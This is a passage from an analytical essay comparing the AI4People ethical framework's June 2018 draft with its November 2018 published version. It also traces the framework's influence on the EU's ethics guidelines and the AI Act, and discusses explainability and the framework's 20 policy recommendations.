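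Cheon also argues that both the loan officer and the applicant are owed an explanation. The officer needs one to decide whether to accept or overrule the system's advice, and the applicant needs one to know whether her trust in it is justified. Robbins had wanted explanations to go to the officer, arguing that an applicant cannot judge whether her debts are too high for her income. Cheon replies that explanations have purposes other than control over the decision. A more practical reason to give the applicant an explanation is that she is the person most likely to notice that the bank has her income wrong.

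Both groups need the explanation to be true, and Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, doubts that current tools can ensure this. Popular methods such as SHAP use a second model to estimate how much each input contributed to the first model's output. Robbins compares this to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose a candidate, without speaking to its members. The tool might report that race played no part when the model had relied on a combination of details that stood in for race.

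He thinks such explanations can suggest hypotheses to scientists but have no ethical value. People do not need an explanation when they can check the output. If AI classifies a mole as cancerous, for example, a biopsy can show whether it is. They do need one when they cannot check the output, as with the "best" candidate for a job, but then they cannot tell whether the explanation is accurate.

Both halves of this argument are too strong. Doctors are unlikely to order a biopsy of a mole that the AI has classified as harmless, so its most dangerous mistakes may go unchecked. And researchers can test an explanation tool by building a model with a known bias and seeing whether the tool finds it, although this would not prove that the tool can find unintended biases. These objections do not undermine Robbins's practical advice, which is to avoid opaque models altogether where people need to understand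 a decision. This is a stricter rule than Cowls and Floridi drew from their principle.

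## What the published AI4People framework kept, changed and added

The June paper lacks practical guidance, such as a rule against opaque models. Cowls and Floridi wrote of moving "from principles to proposed policies, best practices, and concrete recommendations", but they made no recommendations themselves. In November 2018, AI4People's committee added 20 recommendations to an analysis taken, often sentence for sentence, from the June paper.

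Floridi and colleagues kept the four opportunities and their paired risks, the dual advantage, the four bioethics principles and explicability, all in the same order. The table shows the main differences.

| Part | June paper | Published framework |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Cowls and Floridi | Committee of 12 experts, with Cowls as rapporteur |
| Risk to self-realisation | Devaluing human "skills" | Devaluing human "abilities"; unequal costs and benefits |
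| Climate example | "Engineering society" | "Designing societal frameworks" |
| Dual advantage | Helps to avoid costly mistakes | Also an "early warning system" |
| Declarations compared | Five, with 44 principles | Six, with 47 principles |
| Autonomy | "Decide-or-delegate" | "Decide-to-delegate" |
| Explicability | Intelligibility and accountability | The same, each with a defining question |
| Recommendations | None | 20 |

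Floridi and colleagues did not say why they reworded the text. Most of the changes are small, but a few commit them to different claims.

### Changes of substance

The clearest change concerns jobs. In June, Cowls and Floridi wrote that the danger lay in how fast AI makes old skills obsolete. The November text adds "the unequal distributions of the costs and benefits that result", and calls for solidarity between the people who lose out today and those who will gain tomorrow. Suppose AI displaced a country's translators over 20 years and their former employers kept all the savings. Under the June wording, such a gradual change would be little cause for concern, but under the November wording the unequal result is itself a risk. The addition also partly corrects the June paper's use of "we" without distinguishing between groups of people.

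The committee also revised the comparison between self-nudging and a diet. Cowls and Floridi imagined people who don't buy chocolate because they "need to be on a diet". In the published framework, these people have "earlier chosen" their diet, and self-nudging is now the only form of nudging that preserves autonomy. This is an improvement, because people can need a diet without agreeing to one. It also makes the problem of people who oppose such a system harder, because nudging them would now violate their autonomy by definition.

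On autonomy, the June paper allowed people to delegate a decision when "other interests such as efficiency" outweighed the loss of control. In the November text, delegation needs "overriding reasons, such as efficacy". A bank that hands its loan decisions to AI purely to save staff time has an interest in efficiency but would struggle to call that an overriding reason unless the AI also made better decisions.

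The published framework is also clearer about who is responsible for harm. Cowls and Floridi had wanted "the technology", including its developers and deployers, to be accountable for serious harm. Floridi and colleagues instead named "the people and organisations developing and deploying it", which makes it harder for a company to blame its software. They dropped the word "serious" too, so the demand now covers any negative outcome.

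Floridi and colleagues added a useful qualification to the section on the dual advantage, but no evidence. They wrote that the public may reject a course of action "even when legally unquestionable". The argument already depended on this point, because ethics can save a company from mistakes that the law allows only if some lawful conduct can harm the company. They also described ethics as a warning system for risks that could endanger a whole organisation, but gave no example of an organisation that had heeded or ignored such a warning.

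### Changes of tone and clarity

"Designing societal frameworks" sounds less authoritarian than "engineering society", but both refer to the same policy of using an algorithmic system to encourage people to cut emissions. Changing "skills" to "abilities" also mostly affects the tone. An ability can be broader than a trained skill, but the examples are still medical diagnosis and aviation, and the paragraph under the new heading still includes a warning about deskilling.

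"Decide-or-delegate" suggests a choice between making a decision and handing it over, while "decide-to-delegate" emphasizes the choice to hand it over. Under both names, people keep the power to choose and to reverse their choice.

The two questions added to explicability are more helpful. Intelligibility now answers "how does it work?" and accountability answers "who is responsible for the way it works?" Neither idea was new, but readers of the June paper had to work out the difference from its argument. The questions also make it clear that the principle requires little by itself. A bank could name its head of lending as the person responsible and still give a rejected applicant no way to appeal.

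### From 44 principles to 47

The sixth declaration came from the Partnership on AI, an organisation whose members include academics, civil society groups and companies that build AI. The declaration had eight tenets. Floridi and colleagues counted only the first, sixth and seventh, which brought the total to 47 principles, and left out the rest as objectives internal to the organisation.

The published framework called the overlap among the declarations "impressive and reassuring", where the June paper had said only "impressive". But adding the Partnership's tenets weakened the agreement on autonomy. Four of the original five declarations stated that principle explicitly and the tenets did not, so the share fell from four in five to four in six.

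One tenet also shows how uncertain the sorting is. The demand that AI technologies "benefit and empower as many people as possible" appears in both the Asilomar principles and the Partnership's tenets. Floridi and colleagues quote it under beneficence when it comes from the Partnership and under justice when it comes from Asilomar. Either heading is defensible, but the same demand then supports two different principles. When two declarations share a phrase word for word, the phrase in the later one may come from the earlier one, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than two independent statements.

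### Twenty recommendations for Europe

Most of what the committee itself contributed is in the recommendations. Floridi and colleagues say the committee's members developed these together, and call the result "a European approach" that should complement approaches from elsewhere. In the white-paper version, Floridi describes the recommendations as tailored to Europe and as the final element of the ethical framework. "Framework" is broader here than in the June paper, where it meant only the five principles.

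| Kind | Numbers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | 1–3 | Whether courts can remedy harm from AI; which decisions nobody should delegate to it |
| Develop | 4–11 | Audits for unfair bias; an EU oversight agency; an index of how trustworthy products are |
| Incentivise | 12–17 | Money for environmentally friendly AI; zones for testing AI under lighter rules |
| Support | 18–20 | Professional codes of conduct; training for company boards; courses in schools |

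Some of the recommendations are quite specific. The oversight agency would evaluate AI products much as the European Medicines Agency evaluates drugs, alongside a system for monitoring products after release. A European AI Adjustment Fund, modelled on an existing EU fund for globalisation, would help workers move to new kinds of jobs. Other recommendations give little detail, such as the call for a "sustained, increased and coherent" research effort, which has no budget.

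Recommendation 2 gives the loan applicant some of the say he lacked under the June paper's principle of autonomy. Floridi and colleagues propose that governments, industry and civil society use participatory methods to settle which tasks people should keep. The applicant still would not control the bank's choice, but as a citizen he could help decide whether the bank had that choice.

### What became of explicability

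Three of the committee's recommendations turn explicability into policy. Recommendation 4, on intelligibility, calls for a framework under which people can get a "factual, direct, and clear" explanation of how an AI system reached a socially significant decision, especially when something has gone wrong. Professional associations would help write versions for different industries, so that banks and hospitals, for example, could explain their decisions differently.

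Recommendation 5 extends this to the courts, which would need new procedures and better computer systems to examine algorithmic decisions. A court might, for instance, order a company to disclose commercially sensitive information in a dispute over intellectual property. Where disclosure would be too dangerous, perhaps for reasons of national security, Floridi and colleagues suggest technical substitutes such as zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods that let one party prove a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A government agency might use one to prove that its system had applied the same rule to every applicant for a security clearance. This would give the court some assurance, but a rejected applicant would still not know what the rule was or have an explanation for the decision.

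In Recommendation 7, on accountability, Floridi and colleagues want people to have an accessible way to obtain a remedy, with responsibility clearly allocated to people or organisations. They suggest an AI ombudsperson, a guided complaints procedure like a freedom-of-information request, and compulsory liability insurance for some classes of AI. The premiums would make unreliable products more expensive.

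They expect all of these remedies to rely on the explanations in Recommendation 4, but the case of wrongful loan refusals showed that compensation need not. In a footnote to Recommendation 1, they propose starting from the Roman law maxim that whoever gains the advantage from a situation must also bear its inconvenience. This is a better basis for compensation, because a victim's remedy would then not depend on how well engineers understand their own product.

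### Do the recommendations follow from the principles?

The AI4People recommendations are only loosely tied to the framework's principles. The committee cross-referenced the recommendations to one another but did not state which principle each one serves, and explicability is the only principle mentioned by name in any of them. Readers can usually infer the link. For example, audits for unfair bias serve justice, funding for environmentally friendly AI serves beneficence, and the list of decisions that people should keep for themselves serves autonomy.

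A principle can give a reason to act without determining which action to take. Someone who accepts all five principles might still prefer giving existing regulators more power to creating an EU agency, or might think that professional codes of conduct make an agency unnecessary. Floridi and colleagues recommend both the agency and the codes. They do not rank their 20 proposals or estimate the cost, so a government that could afford only some of them would get no help in choosing.

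Some recommendations draw more on the first half of the paper than on the principles. The test zones, which Floridi and colleagues call "lawfully de-regulated", most directly address the fear that society will underuse AI, and the adjustment fund most directly addresses the risk that people's skills will lose their value.

Floridi and colleagues single out privacy as a concern under non-maleficence and find it in all six declarations, yet none of their 20 recommendations mentions it. Nor does any deal with an AI arms race or with limits on future capabilities, which they quote from the Asilomar principles. Omitting privacy may do little harm in Europe, which already had a general data protection law, but if they had derived the recommendations systematically from the principles, they would at least have explained the omission.

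### The EU's ethics guidelines

In the 2019 article, Floridi and Cowls reported that the EU's ethics guidelines had "largely adopted" the framework. The European Commission had set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) in June 2018 to write these guidelines. Floridi was one of its 52 members, as he and Cowls disclosed.

The claim fits the first version well. AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published on 18 December, less than a month after the framework appeared online, has the same five principles, including beneficence ("Do good"). The group wrote that AI4People had "proposed and justified" them. It also credited Floridi and colleagues with the idea, from Recommendation 12, that "environmentally friendly" is a stronger standard than "sustainable". However, the group described the framework as a survey of 45 principles, nine from the European Group on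 Ethics and 36 others, when the correct total is 47.

The group adopted only part of the argument. Cowls and Floridi drew their principles from the agreement among reputable declarations, whereas AI HLEG grounded its own in the rights set out in the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. For example, it derived autonomy from respect for human dignity and presented informed consent as a way of putting autonomy into practice. This gave the principles a firmer footing in Europe, because the Charter binds EU institutions, unlike declarations such as the Asilomar AI Principles.

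After more than 500 people had commented on the draft, the group published its final text on 8 April 2019. The final text dropped beneficence and kept four principles, which the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* lists as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

Smuha, who had coordinated the group, names beneficence among its most controversial points in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She adds that the disagreements often did not follow the lines between industry, academia and civil society, but she does not report what the objections were. Part of the principle's content survived in "societal and environmental wellbeing", one of the seven practical requirements the group derived from its principles.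 Even so, a company selling a harmless but useless app would fall short of the draft's principle of doing good but could satisfy all four principles in the final text.

Explicability remained one of the principles, but its two halves became separate requirements, transparency and accountability. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* specifies under transparency that explanations should suit the person who receives them. A loan officer and an applicant could therefore expect different explanations of the same refusal.

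"Largely adopted" is a fair description of both the draft and the final text, if "largely" means four of the five principles for the final one. Floridi and Cowls were less exact in their table, where they credit the expert group with all five even though they cite both texts.

Because Floridi sat on the expert group, the adoption is weaker evidence of the framework's merits than adoption by an outside body would have been. He did not control the outcome, however, as the group adopted the guidelines by consensus and dropped one of his principles. Some of the resemblance may also come from the statement by the European Group on Ethics, which Smuha describes as the expert group's first theoretical input and which was among the declarations Cowls and Floridi had used. The best evidence of direct influence is explicability, a concept the expert group explicitly took from AI4People.

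### Did the framework lead to the AI Act?

The AI4People Institute, the forum's present-day successor, says on its website that the expert group "fully adopted" the framework, and places AI4People "at the origin of the regulatory process that led to the AI Act", the EU's 2024 law on AI. The group's final guidelines dropped beneficence, so the framework was not fully adopted there. The institute also writes that the Commission created the group "afterwards", but the group first met on 28 June 2018, five months before the framework came out.

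The Act gives the claim about its origin some indirect support. In one of the recitals, the opening paragraphs in which EU legislators explain a law, they recall the "seven non-binding ethical principles" in the 2019 guidelines, but they credit the expert group and do not mention AI4People. The number seven matches the guidelines' practical requirements, not the four principles the group had adapted from the framework. The legislators also say that the binding rules rest on a "risk-based approach", which imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of AI. Floridi and colleagues proposed compulsory insurance for certain classes of AI, but no general system of risk levels.

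The dates also weaken the institute's claim. As Smuha recounts, the Commission advertised for members of the expert group in March 2018, before it published its AI strategy with the ethical and legal pillar. The European Council, made up of the EU's heads of government, had already invited the Commission to propose a European approach. AI4People had launched in February, so its members may have encouraged the process, but it was well under way by the time their framework was published.

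The expert group's second report, from June 2019, is a more direct precursor of the Act. In it, the group asked the EU to consider making traceability, audits and advance oversight compulsory for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. The published framework was an early influence on European thinking about AI, and its influence on the Act came through guidelines that the Act describes as non-binding.

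### The framework in 2026

People still cite the framework often, although the figures conflict. The Technical University of Munich, where one committee member worked, has a record of the article by Floridi and colleagues that showed 3,188 Scopus citations in August 2026. The institute's website gives 956 citations from Scopus and about 2,517 from the publisher, Springer. The OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI also lists the framework, under the title *AI4People's Ethical Framework for a Good Society*. Citations and a catalogue entry cannot show that anyone has changed an AI system because of the framework.

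One example of the framework in use is the AI4People Institute's *Playbook*, which breaks AI ethics into practical steps, with exercises and real cases, for organisations of any kind. The institute says organisations can apply it in proportion to their needs, however their AI systems are classified. It calls the current version a beta and is still inviting comments.

The institute's case for the *Playbook* is essentially the dual advantage argument, but it promises more, calling an ethical perspective "the most effective way to prevent costly mistakes". Supporting that claim would require comparing ethics with alternatives such as more thorough testing or stricter law, and the institute makes no such comparison when it presents the *Playbook*.
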